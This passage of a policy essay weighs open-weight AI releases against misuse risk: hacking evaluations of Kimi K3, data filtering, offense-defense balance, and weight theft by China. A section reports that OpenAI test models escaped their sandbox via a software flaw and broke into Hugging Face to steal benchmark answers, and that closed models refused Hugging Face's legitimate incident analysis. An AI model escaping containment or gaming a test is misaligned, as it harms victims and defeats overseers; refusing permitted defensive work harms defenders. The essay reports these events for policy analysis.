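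AISI and CAISI then tried Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the same network, where it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven out of ten. Kimi K3 was weaker at turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript software into working attacks. It did not gain the ability to run its own code on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the leading models did in 20 on average.

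The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, once someone tells it to and gives it a way into the network. The simulation was easier than most real attacks would be, because nobody was defending the network, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure that a route to the goal existed.

These scores understate how useful an open model is to a criminal compared with a closed one. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the versions on sale have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal may therefore get more from Kimi K3 than from a stronger OpenAI or Anthropic model that refuses to help. Ladish had expected something like this in 2024. He said that most attackers who used AI then chose GPT-4 because they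 wanted the best model, but that Llama 3.1 405B might be the first open model they would prefer.

The test partly addressed NTIA's concern that evidence would come too late, because Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as an online service before publishing the weights. The two institutes were therefore able to report on it four days before the planned release. Moonshot still published the weights that month. Early evidence is of limited use unless the developer, or someone with authority over the developer, is prepared to act on it.

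### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Since people can remove safeguards, some developers filter training data to try to keep the model from learning dangerous abilities. For gpt-oss, OpenAI removed harmful material, especially on biological weapons, and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. The halving seems to have made little difference. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way, and the two did about equally well on biology tests.

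Moonshot tried the same approach with hacking. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company announced it had reduced the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it was about to publish. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot had removed hacking material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. The model's predecessor had scored 33 percent.

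The filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But Kimi K3.1 Pro still gained 48 points over its predecessor, compared with the 57.5 it would have gained without the filtering, so it was much better at hacking even though Moonshot had deliberately held it back. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model differs from Kimi K3 mainly in having had much more training after the basic stage, across hundreds of kinds of task. This suggests that most of its hacking ability came with general skill at programming and carrying out long tasks, which Moonshot could hardly remove without making the model worse at what customers want.

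Moonshot still deserves credit for measuring the danger before publishing the weights and for accepting a lower score. Maier found its frankness about this unusual for a product launch. Filtering also has an advantage over refusals, because an attacker has to teach the model something new rather than just stop it from refusing. It is unclear how long that would take with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Someone with the money and the right data could try to put back what Moonshot left out, and the attackers most able to do so are also among the most dangerous.

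### Whether the search engine is still the right comparison

In 2024, comparison with a search engine was a demanding test, and Llama 3.1 seems to have passed it. But AISI finds that the best models now outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory procedures and working out why an experiment has failed. In 2023, the best models could do hacking tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience, and in 2025 they could do some that usually require more than ten years.

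An AI agent can do much of the work that a search engine leaves to the person reading the results, and it can repeat an attempt a hundred times. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at its 20-hour network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although neither model completed the attack.

For hacking, the comparison no longer helps decide whether to release a leading open model, because such a model plainly adds to what a person with a search engine could do. The evidence on biological and chemical weapons is less direct, since most of it comes from testing models rather than people using them. NTIA also pointed out that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which may be harder to get than information. An uplift test with an internet-only group is still the best way to find out how much a model helps with these weapons. The search comparison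 also remains reasonable for small models that mostly repeat their training data.

A company that wants to publish a powerful model can instead compare it with the open models already available. With Kimi K3 free to download, an American company could truthfully say that many new models add little risk. That is a fair argument for letting the company publish, but it doesn't show that people are safe from the models already out.

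## Whether large defenders can check small attackers

Zuckerberg allows that AI may one day give individuals new ways to cause harm, but he expects governments and institutions to use their greater computing power to stop them. In a passage quoted by TIME, he says this holds "as long as everyone has access to similar generations of models".

Computing power determines how much work a model can do. A bank with a hundred times as many chips as a thief can run a hundred copies of the same model to search the bank's software for flaws, while the thief runs one copy to look for a way in. But this advantage lets large defenders check small attackers only if the extra work determines whether an attack succeeds, and if the institutions that can afford it are protecting the people under attack.

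### How Meta protects its own networks

Zuckerberg's example of a large defender is Meta, which protects its social networks by running AI systems on a huge scale. He had described this work in an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Mark Zuckerberg*. Meta had sorted the harmful things people do on its networks into 18 or 19 categories and built AI systems to find them. Hate speech is one of the easier categories to handle, he said, because "people aren't getting better at being racist". Governments that interfere in elections are harder to stop, since they study each technique Meta blocks and come back with a new one. He called this an arms race and thought Meta was winning.

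Mowshowitz agrees that Meta protects its networks to some extent, but thinks it succeeds because its tools are better than its opponents'. Zuckerberg had similarly told Patel that Meta fights misinformation with AI systems "smarter than the adversarial ones". If Meta publishes its best model, the people it is fighting get that model too. Mowshowitz sees no reason to arm one's opponents, "other than a deeply strange sense of honor", and no reason to assume that more computing power would make up for doing so.

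Meta would still have advantages over a spammer who used Meta's best model. It can see what people post, how old an account is and whom it contacts, and it can delete thousands of accounts at once. But it has these advantages because it owns the platform where the attack happens. When a fraudster phones a retired man using a synthetic copy of his granddaughter's voice, nobody has comparable information or control. Mowshowitz made this point about misuse in general, complaining that Zuckerberg doesn't explain in the letter how openness would protect people where there is no clear defender.

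Many defenders have had better models than attackers can download, because the best closed models have stayed some months ahead of open ones. A bank can buy access to the newest closed model and defend itself against criminals who use an older open one. The bank has this advantage only because other companies did not follow Zuckerberg's advice. If Llama had become the most advanced model in the industry, as he predicted, criminals would have had the best model too.

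### One patch or a thousand targets

The offense-defense balance is whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more once it has spread. It varies greatly by type of attack.

Suppose the maker of a web browser uses AI to find a flaw and fixes it. The browser updates itself, so one fix soon protects hundreds of millions of computers. Attackers who spent months learning to exploit the flaw have to start again. Extra computing power is very valuable to a defender in this case, because each flaw the defender finds and fixes makes every copy of the browser safer.

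Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each run a different collection of old systems, so a repair at one does nothing for the others. An attacker tries each hospital once, with a 0.1 percent chance of getting in. The chance that all 1,000 keep the attacker out is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent, so the attacker has about a 63 percent chance of getting into at least one. If every hospital became ten times harder to break into, this would fall to 9.5 percent, but an attacker who could then make ten times as many attempts would be back at 63 percent. AI makes repeated attempts cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on its practice network with GLM-5.2 would cost $46, and at that price, trying all 1,000 hospitals would cost $46,000.

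Andrea Miotti of ControlAI made the same objection in his reply to the letter. With catastrophic dangers, he told TIME, "offense needs only to get lucky once", while defenders have to be lucky every time. How much this matters depends on what one successful attack can do. A break-in at one hospital may be a disaster for its patients, but other hospitals keep working and can learn from it. A contagious virus released in one city can reach all the others.

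In hacking, the attacker sometimes has to be lucky every time too. After getting into a network, an intruder who wants to take it over must usually complete many more steps without being noticed, which helps only organizations that are watching their networks. AISI's practice attack had 32 steps. If a defender had a 10 percent chance of spotting the intruder at each one, only about 3 percent of attacks would reach the end undetected.

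### When both sides improve

If everyone has similar AI models, attackers and defenders improve together. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied what happens when both sides invest more in a conflict. In their simple models of ground invasions and hacking, increased investment by both sides favors the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

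In hacking, this happens because an attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed, but a program that doesn't change has only so many flaws. Imagine a program with ten. If the attacker has a chance *a* of finding any given flaw and the defender has a chance *d*, the attacker's chance of finding at least one that the defender missed is 1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *d*))¹⁰. Some invented figures show how this changes:

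| Defender's chance of finding each flaw | Attacker's chance of finding each flaw | Attacker's chance of a way in |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 99% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% |

When both sides improve equally, the program becomes much less safe before it becomes safe again. Zuckerberg could therefore be right about AI's eventual effect on computer security but wrong about the years before that. The table also shows that when defenders find 90 percent of the flaws, an attacker who finds 90 percent usually gets in, but one who finds only 10 percent usually fails. Zuckerberg's argument works if defenders can get that far ahead just by running the same model on more chips, but Mowshowitz is right if they need a better model.

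Real programs are less favorable to defenders than this one, because programmers keep adding code with new flaws, and a defender who finds a flaw still has to fix it.

Some evidence suggests that attackers don't always have the advantage. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which AI agents tried to break into one another's machines while keeping their own services running. The researchers counted a defense as successful only if the service stayed up, and found no statistically significant difference between how often agents broke in and how often they defended successfully. The test may have missed a real difference, but it doesn't support the idea that attackers are bound to win. In these contests, though, an AI agent guarded every machine.

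### Defenders with few computers

Many organizations don't install the free security updates they are offered. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Only 40 percent used two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password, and only 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year.

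Murphy and Stone call such companies "trailing-edge organizations". In their view, neglecting security has often been a reasonable gamble, because skilled criminals are scarce and prefer richer targets. AI does work that used to need a skilled criminal, which makes small companies worth attacking. They expect Google and similar companies to use AI to find and fix their own security flaws quickly, but they think most trailing-edge organizations will spend more on security only after attackers have done them serious damage.

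Zuckerberg's argument relies on defenders having more computing power than attackers, which isn't true of every defender. Institutions as a group have far more computing power than criminals, but a small manufacturer can't use Google's data centers to defend itself, and a criminal gang can rent more computing power for a week than the manufacturer has ever owned. Large companies protect others when they repair widely used software, but those repairs don't help when the weak point is the manufacturer's own fifteen-year-old ordering system.

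Many small companies neglect updates because nobody has time to install them. An AI agent that did this reliably would remove much of the problem, and an open model might make such an agent affordable. But companies would still have to set it up before an attack, and a criminal needs to find only some that haven't.

Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute applied a similar objection to whole countries. Chaudhry, who grew up in Pakistan, told TIME that AI-powered hacking and disinformation are much more dangerous to countries with young institutions and little money. A rich country's government may be able to outspend its criminals on computing, but a poor country's government may face criminals abroad with more computing power than it has. But a poor country gains more from a free model, since it can't train its own and may struggle to pay for a closed one.

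Chaudhry also pointed out that some large actors are dangerous. He expected the most authoritarian states to adapt models like Llama to hold on to power and commit injustices. In Zuckerberg's argument, the government has more computing power than the bad actor, but a repressive government may see a journalist or an opposition party as the bad actor. The rule that the side with more computing power wins would then favor the repressive government. Open models would give the journalist some help, but by Zuckerberg's own reasoning, not enough to overcome the government's advantage.

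### Whether biology works like software

Zuckerberg had admitted a limit to his argument before he wrote the letter. In the April 2024 interview, Patel imagined showing a future model a Petri dish and having it explain why his smallpox sample hadn't grown. He asked how Meta could prevent this when anyone could remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it.

Zuckerberg agreed that some people would try to strip out the safeguards. He explained the hacking risk by comparing a very intelligent AI to a person who travels back in time a year or two, knowing the security holes discovered since. Such a person could break into almost anything. He said society deals with this danger partly through open-source software, because banks, hospitals and governments can all benefit from the same improvements. He worried more about one untrustworthy government or company having a much stronger AI than everyone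 else.

Patel said he would prefer that future if it worked, but he wanted to know how open models would stop someone with a bioweapon. Zuckerberg answered that a person using a weaker AI to hack a system protected by a stronger one will succeed less often. "What if bioweapons aren't like that?" Patel asked. "I don't know that everything in the world is like that," Zuckerberg replied. He suggested that developers could leave some knowledge out of a model's training. He also said a sufficiently bad actor could be a risk if nobody else had AI to counter him.

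That was an honest answer, and it leaves a large hole in the argument, because bioweapons are among the harms people fear most from AI. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain what makes biology different. They wanted to know when publishing research does more to help people misuse a technology and when it does more to help people prevent misuse. Publication helps attackers most when they couldn't have made the discovery themselves but are able to use it. It helps defenders most when a good defense exists and spreads cheaply. Their examples differ widely:

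| What people publish | Defense | How the defense spreads |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | A patch, often ready within weeks | Automatic updates |
| How to make a dangerous virus | A vaccine or treatment, if scientists can develop one | From person to person, by hand |
| How to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Different locks | Building by building |
| How to imitate a voice | People stop trusting voices on the phone | Through a change in everyone's habits |

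They add the example of nuclear weapons, where a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. In their view, AI mostly resembles the imitated voice, because it can take the place of a person in ordinary life and people can't easily change how they live. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

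Shevlane and Dafoe note that published weights are especially useful to people who can't afford to train a model, the small actors in Zuckerberg's argument. Their analysis considers only the effect on security and leaves out the benefits to science and the economy, so a developer could accept all of it and still decide that a model is worth publishing.

More computing power would help biological defenders less than it helps a browser maker. A government with large data centers might design a vaccine in a few days, but it would still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and give it to millions of people while the virus spread. Miotti warned that a virus can kill within days while a treatment may take years to reach people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

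### The superintelligent lawyer

Zuckerberg gave the balance of power a much larger role in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, published on 10 August 2026. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, meaning an AI better than any human lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when he was in the wrong. If everyone had one, Zuckerberg argues, courts would be fairer than they are now, when one side often has more skill and money. He makes the same argument about hacking. One person with a superintelligence for cybersecurity could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, people would use it to make every system more secure.

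A lawsuit is a much more orderly contest than a hacking attack. Both sides know about it in advance, follow the same rules and argue before a judge. A hacker chooses the victim and the moment, and the victim may not find out for weeks. The example also conflicts with Zuckerberg's expectation that defenders will get "significantly more intelligence from the same models" by running them on more computers. A rich litigant could also run the same models on more computers, and so would still have the better lawyer.

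Zuckerberg wants a balance of power that favors individuals over governments and companies. He also wants the defenders who keep bad actors in check to always have more power and resources than those they restrain. These goals are hard to combine. Democracies try to achieve both by having a strong police force and limiting it with courts and elections, but giving everyone the same model doesn't create those limits.

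Zuckerberg has also moved closer to Mowshowitz's position. In 2024 he relied on everyone having similar models, but in the essay he adds that defenders will in some cases have more advanced ones. He proposes that leading AI companies give the US government checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. The government could use these to find and repair weaknesses in critical systems before the public gets the finished model. The companies would also lend engineers and help the police identify people who misuse AI.

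A head start would give the defenders of power grids and water systems a real advantage if they had enough time to use it. But Zuckerberg warns that the United States could lose its lead if an American release were delayed by even a month, so he can't want the head start to be very long. The slow response to Project Glasswing's reports suggests that repairs can take longer than that.

Elsewhere in the essay, Zuckerberg writes that an AI system able to improve itself might get 100 or more times as much intelligence from the same electricity. It could then outmatch everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's computing power. He proposes that Meta and companies with similar aims build enough computing power to stay competitive. But if a better method can have the same effect as a hundredfold increase in hardware, a government with the largest data centers can't be sure of beating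 a smaller opponent.

Platformer objected that the essay turns AI safety into a question of who has power, when people also need to know whether they can control these systems. Zuckerberg's answer is that many agents with different goals will check one another, as competitors do in an economy. This might prevent a single AI from dominating the rest, but it would not stop agents from harming bystanders in the meantime.

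### The attack on Hugging Face

Zuckerberg cites an attack from a month earlier, during which he says the model-sharing site Hugging Face relied on open models "to patch vulnerabilities." The incident offers some support for his view, but Hugging Face used the open model for a different task, and the attacker was not a small actor.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into the company's systems. The agent uploaded a malicious dataset, which ran code on one of the machines that process datasets. The agent then collected passwords and keys and moved through several groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was.

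Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, with some safeguards turned off to see how much the models could do. They were supposed to have no internet access except to install software through an intermediary program. They found a previously unknown flaw in that program and used it to reach the open internet. They then guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

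Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July. The agent took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. It ran its most destructive commands only as simulations, and its only goal seems to have been to get the answers. A criminal with the same abilities could have done much more damage.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort through security alerts. To work out what the agent had done, the company's staff first tried closed models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. These models turned down much of the work because it involved real attack commands, and their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and reconstructed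 the attack in hours rather than days. No stolen passwords or attack code left the company.

OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already using open models for this work when the two companies got in touch, so the claim that open models helped is well supported. But Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 with analyzing the attack and doesn't say the model patched anything. Hugging Face also wrote that the experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

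The incident reverses the roles in Zuckerberg's argument. The attacking models belonged to OpenAI, one of the richest AI companies in the world, and Hugging Face, a smaller company, had to defend itself with a weaker model. Hugging Face detected and stopped them, which suggests that a defender doesn't always need the best AI. But it stopped them only after they had spent days in its systems and reached the test answers. OpenAI had far more computing power but was slower to realize what its own models were doing. Forlini, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI employees began to see signs of the escape on the weekend of 18 July, after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the incident.

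Keeping the models closed didn't prevent the attack, and closed models' safeguards got in the way of the defense. The law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that the defender had less access to capable tools than the attacker, because OpenAI had switched off the restrictions on its own models. A company with closed models can partly fix this by giving trusted defenders a version that refuses less. After the attack, OpenAI added Hugging Face to its program for doing this. If such programs worked well, defenders would have better models than criminals without anyone publishing the weights.

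However, a small hospital is unlikely to have applied for such a program before an attack, and it can't wait for approval during one. It wouldn't need permission to use an open model. Hugging Face advised other organizations to keep a capable model ready on their own machines, which is good advice and a real argument for open weights. But criminals can also download GLM-5.2, so the incident doesn't show whether its release helped defenders more than attackers overall.

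### Amodei's reply

The industry letter that Microsoft published in July 2026 similarly argued that defenders need "models with comparable capabilities" to those attackers use. Dario Amodei answered on 27 July in a statement that Anthropic published. He agreed with much of the letter and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but he disagreed that giving everyone access to powerful AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it was at least as likely to help attackers more.

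His example was biology, where he worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with easily obtained materials. He wrote that defending against it would take years of practical work even in the best case, and he cited Operation Warp Speed, the US program to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. Patel had put this question to Zuckerberg two years earlier, and the signers of the letter, who mostly discuss hacking, don't answer it.

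In his August essay, Zuckerberg is more cautious about biology than about hacking. He calls for "additional humility" because there are few historical examples to judge by. He writes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused a serious problem, perhaps because it is less profitable than hacking. He proposes that governments control dangerous materials, which he expects to be easier than controlling knowledge, and approve new medicines faster.

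Controls on materials are a sensible defense whether models are open or closed, though they work less well if Amodei is right that an attacker could use widely available materials. The rarity of past biological attacks is less reassuring, because it may be due to a lack of skill that AI could supply. Murphy and Stone similarly describe companies that went unharmed because few criminals had the skill to attack them.

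Amodei wants governments to require tests for hacking, biological weapons and misaligned behavior before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He did not ask for a ban on open models. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He accepts that the requirement would have to apply worldwide, including in China, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

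Mishcon de Reya considered this the right structure but didn't want AI companies alone to set the thresholds, since a large company can afford testing more easily than a small one. The firm also observed that withholding weights hinders less capable attackers but does little against anyone able to train or steal a model. This seriously limits what closed models can achieve. But Zuckerberg's argument is about the less capable attackers, and in their case the firm's observation supports closing the weights.

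Zuckerberg and Amodei disagree most about what to do while the evidence is uncertain. Amodei wants tests to determine whether a model is too dangerous before anyone releases it. Zuckerberg writes that "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful examples begin to appear in biology, but by then nobody could recall the weights of an open model that had already been released.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) raises the possibility that tests are better at detecting danger than at showing that a model is safe. Tests can also measure how much a model helps an attacker make a virus, but not how quickly a country could produce and distribute a vaccine. Whoever decides whether to release the model would have to estimate that separately, and the estimate would be different for the United States and for Pakistan.

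## Whether closing weights would keep models from China

Zuckerberg trusted large defenders to contain criminals, but China is a large actor too, with data centers and skilled hackers of its own. The letter has a separate argument for this case, which consists of five claims:

1. China can steal the weights of closed models.
2. American AI companies won't prevent it.
3. Closing the weights would therefore shut out only startups, universities and small businesses.
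4. Openness speeds up American progress.
5. By moving faster, the United States and its allies keep their lead.

As TIME reported, Zuckerberg concluded that closing American models "will not work and will only disadvantage the U.S. and its allies." Andrea Miotti of ControlAI replied that Zuckerberg admits hostile actors can easily steal advanced AI, "but his solution is to just give it to them for free."

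Miotti's remark is less decisive than it sounds, because if China were certain to get every new model within days, the United States would lose almost nothing by publishing them, and American startups would gain a lot. The argument therefore depends on how often and how quickly China would steal new models, and on whether a stolen model is equivalent to a published one.

### Stealing a file of several hundred gigabytes

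RAND, an American research organization, interviewed 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It listed 38 ways to get hold of a model's weights, including bribery, stolen passwords and an armed break-in, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them somewhere. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

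RAND then described five levels of security, each designed to stop a stronger kind of attacker:

| Level | Whom it should stop | One of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Proof of identity beyond a password |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights stored only on servers, never on employees' own devices |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Access only through software that makes copying difficult |
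| 4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | A completely isolated network, except for copies serving customers |

RAND considered the fifth level impossible at the time. Companies would need years of work and probably the government's help to reach it. This supports Zuckerberg's low opinion of security in 2024. If the Chinese government had made stealing a particular model a top priority, no American company could have been confident of protecting it. The experts disagreed about how much improving security would help. Some thought nothing could seriously hinder the strongest states, while others thought the third level would be enough against everyone.

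Lennart Heim, whose colleagues wrote the RAND study, thought Zuckerberg was giving up too easily. In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, Heim argued that weights are easier to protect than code or ideas because their size, hundreds of gigabytes, makes theft easier to prevent and notice. At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy the 405 gigabytes of the largest Llama in 54 minutes. If the hardware around the weights limited outgoing data to one megabyte per second, copying them would take almost five days. Customers of a closed model need only its answers, which are tiny compared with the weights. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, but others thought they would do little against theft and badly hamper legitimate work.

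RAND also wanted companies to keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them, and use chips that protect them while the model is running. These measures cost money and slow research, so companies may not adopt them unless governments insist. Farrugia-Roberts, who admitted he lacked the background to judge this with confidence, asked why Silicon Valley couldn't improve its security if the world order was at stake. Mowshowitz agreed with Zuckerberg that the companies' security was "woefully inadequate" and concluded that they should lock down their labs.

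He also quotes Arthur Breitman, who argued that China had failed to steal or copy several important military technologies, such as the design of nuclear submarine propellers. Breitman had no doubt that China could make a model like Llama 3.1, because the model had never involved many secrets. But he called the idea that nothing can stay secret "defeatist, silly, and wrong."

Meta doesn't act as if secrecy were hopeless. It published Llama's weights but withheld many details of how it made them. An engineer who changes jobs can remember such details, but can't memorize 405 billion weights. A later RAND report found that these insights are harder to protect than weights because they are more widely distributed, but that companies can still greatly reduce the risk.

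The leaks that RAND cites are weak evidence about Chinese spying. RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models were Meta's first LLaMA in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024, and both ended up on the public internet. Mowshowitz considered the LLaMA leak an inevitable result of the way Meta had released the model. A theft by a state might never come to light. Many national security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they know of.

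China can therefore plausibly steal closed weights, and Zuckerberg may have been right that companies would not do enough to stop it. But his argument depends on China getting nearly every leading model soon after it is trained, and the known leaks don't show that it can.

### A stolen model and a published one

Heim pointed out that even a successful theft differs from a release, because thieves keep stolen technology secret to exploit it and preserve their access to the source, whereas a release spreads it around the world. He also asked about attackers other than states. A criminal gang that could never break into OpenAI can download Llama, and so can a small dictatorship with few or no hackers.

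Zuckerberg's forecast relies on this difference. He expected that if all models were closed, the leading ones would belong to "a small number of big companies plus our geopolitical adversaries". Mowshowitz found it curious that adversaries who stole American companies' secrets would then be able to keep them from others. Zuckerberg may have assumed that China would guard its advantage. But if a model is worth more to China when few others have it, it is also worth more to the United States when few others have it.

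A Chinese company would also have trouble building a public business on stolen weights, because someone might recognize them. But it can build openly on Llama, as long as it follows Meta's rules and isn't one of the very large companies that the license excludes.

Some Chinese researchers used Llama and ignored Meta's rules for using it. In *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, published on 1 November 2024, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters that six researchers had adapted an early Llama model with 13 billion weights into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting military decisions. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's People's Liberation Army. The researchers hoped to explore using ChatBIT later for strategic planning, simulated training and command decisions. In a separate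 paper, two researchers at a state aircraft company described using Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare.

Meta's policy forbids military applications, and the company called any use by the Chinese army unauthorized. Pomfret and Pang observed that Meta has few ways to enforce that policy because its models are public. Joelle Pineau of Meta doubted that the researchers had achieved much. They had trained ChatBIT on only 100,000 military dialogues, which she called "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models.

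Her comparison understates what fine-tuning can do. Llama had already learned language from an enormous training set, so it needed far less data to learn a new task. The researchers who made GPT-4o malicious used only 6,000 examples. But her doubts about ChatBIT are reasonable. Its makers claimed that it beat some models that were about 90 percent as capable as GPT-4, but they didn't explain how they had measured this or say whether anyone was using ChatBIT. It is therefore weak evidence that a foreign army gained much from Llama, though it is still good evidence that a license can't keep a published model from one.

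William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought it was hopeless to try to keep China "out of the cookie jar". In his view, the best Chinese and American scientists collaborate too much for anyone to exclude China from new developments. This supports Zuckerberg's argument about the spread of ideas, which are harder to contain than weights.

On 4 November, three days after the Reuters investigation, Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024) reported that Meta had made an exception to its ban on military use for American defense agencies and their contractors. NDTV reported that Meta was offering similar terms to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024), the post announcing the change, Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that contractors were already using Llama.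 Oracle was using it to help technicians repair aircraft, and Scale AI was fine-tuning it to plan operations and find adversaries' weaknesses.

A license ban on military use restrains companies that respect licenses, such as Lockheed Martin, but doesn't stop people who ignore them. Meta's exception let the American military and its contractors use Llama, but the model itself gave them no advantage over a rival that could download the same file.

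### A toy calculation of the lead

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the chance of theft. Suppose an American company finishes a model that a Chinese competitor would need eight months to equal by its own efforts. If China steals the weights, it gets them two months after the model is finished. If the company publishes them, it does so after one month. With a chance *p* of theft, the expected American lead in months under closed weights is:

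2*p* + 8(1 − *p*)

| How the company treats its weights | Chance of theft | Expected lead |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | 5% | 7.7 months |
| Leaky | 60% | 4.4 months |
| Very leaky | 95% | 2.3 months |
| Open | – | 1 month |

Publishing shortens the secure company's lead by 6.7 months, the leaky one's by 3.4 months and the very leaky one's by 1.3 months. Zuckerberg's argument is therefore strongest if security is terrible and will stay that way. If companies can improve it, cutting the chance of theft from 95 percent to 60 percent adds 2.1 months to the lead of a company that keeps its weights closed.

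Openness could make up the loss if it speeds up American progress more than Chinese progress. If outside contributions to an open model bring the next American model forward by three months, but Chinese developers learn the same things and finish their next model three months earlier too, the lead doesn't change. A leaky company would need openness to speed up American developers by 3.4 months more than their Chinese rivals.

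The table covers only the lead over China. Startups and universities also gain from an open model, and someone could decide that those gains are worth a smaller lead. Zuckerberg went further and argued that openness would protect the lead.

### Leading by giving models away

Openness probably speeds up research in the United States, because more people can try out ideas on a model they can alter, and everyone, including China, can learn from the results. Farrugia-Roberts asked how developers in democratic countries could enjoy all the benefits of open source while developers working with a hostile state somehow failed to keep up. Mowshowitz called the claim that openness would give democracies an advantage "Obvious Nonsense." He wrote that Linux is great, but nobody maintains it to give America and its allies a lead in operating systems.

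Some benefits of releasing weights might stay in the United States. Meta's engineers know Llama better than the people who download it, and American companies have more advanced chips for applying good ideas. But OpenAI and Anthropic can also read what outsiders discover about open models without releasing their own weights. An American lead built on these advantages wouldn't require the leading company to release its weights.

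Meta's better argument was about who sets the common standard. Clegg expected a global standard for open AI to emerge, as Linux and Android had, "whether the United States engages or not", and to become part of the world's infrastructure, manufacturing, finance and commerce. Zuckerberg told investors in January 2025 that "it's important that it's an American standard", as Fortune reported. On this view, publishing weights can benefit the United States even if Chinese engineers study them. A programmer in Brazil or Kenya who can't afford a closed model, or doesn't trust one, will build on whatever is free, which will be a Chinese model if there is no good American one.

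When Zuckerberg returned to the podcast that April (Patel, *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*), the host asked why such a choice would last, since a developer who had built software around DeepSeek could easily switch it to Llama 4. Even Llama's internal design had changed between its third and fourth generations.

Zuckerberg's promise to developers that open models would free them from lock-in is awkward here, because a standard gives a country lasting power only if others find it hard to abandon. Making Llama easier to replace would help a Brazilian company that uses it but reduce the influence the United States gains from it.

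Zuckerberg answered that models carry values. French users had told Meta that an early Llama sounded like an American who had learned to speak French. He said some models from China had certain values built in, and a light fine-tune would not be enough to change them. He also worried that a model with ties to another government might put weaknesses into the code it wrote, which that government's spies could exploit. Later that year, CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code for a project in Tibet. This made the worry more concrete, although CrowdStrike did not know the cause.

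These are sound reasons to want good American models available to download, but they don't require the United States to publish its best ones. Zuckerberg told Patel that the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 was the most popular. American companies could therefore reach many of the world's developers with small open models and keep their frontier models closed. Mowshowitz would have accepted something like this, since he had no objection to the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1. He complained that Zuckerberg wrote as if the only alternative to open frontier models were no open models at all.

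### How Chinese companies took over the open market

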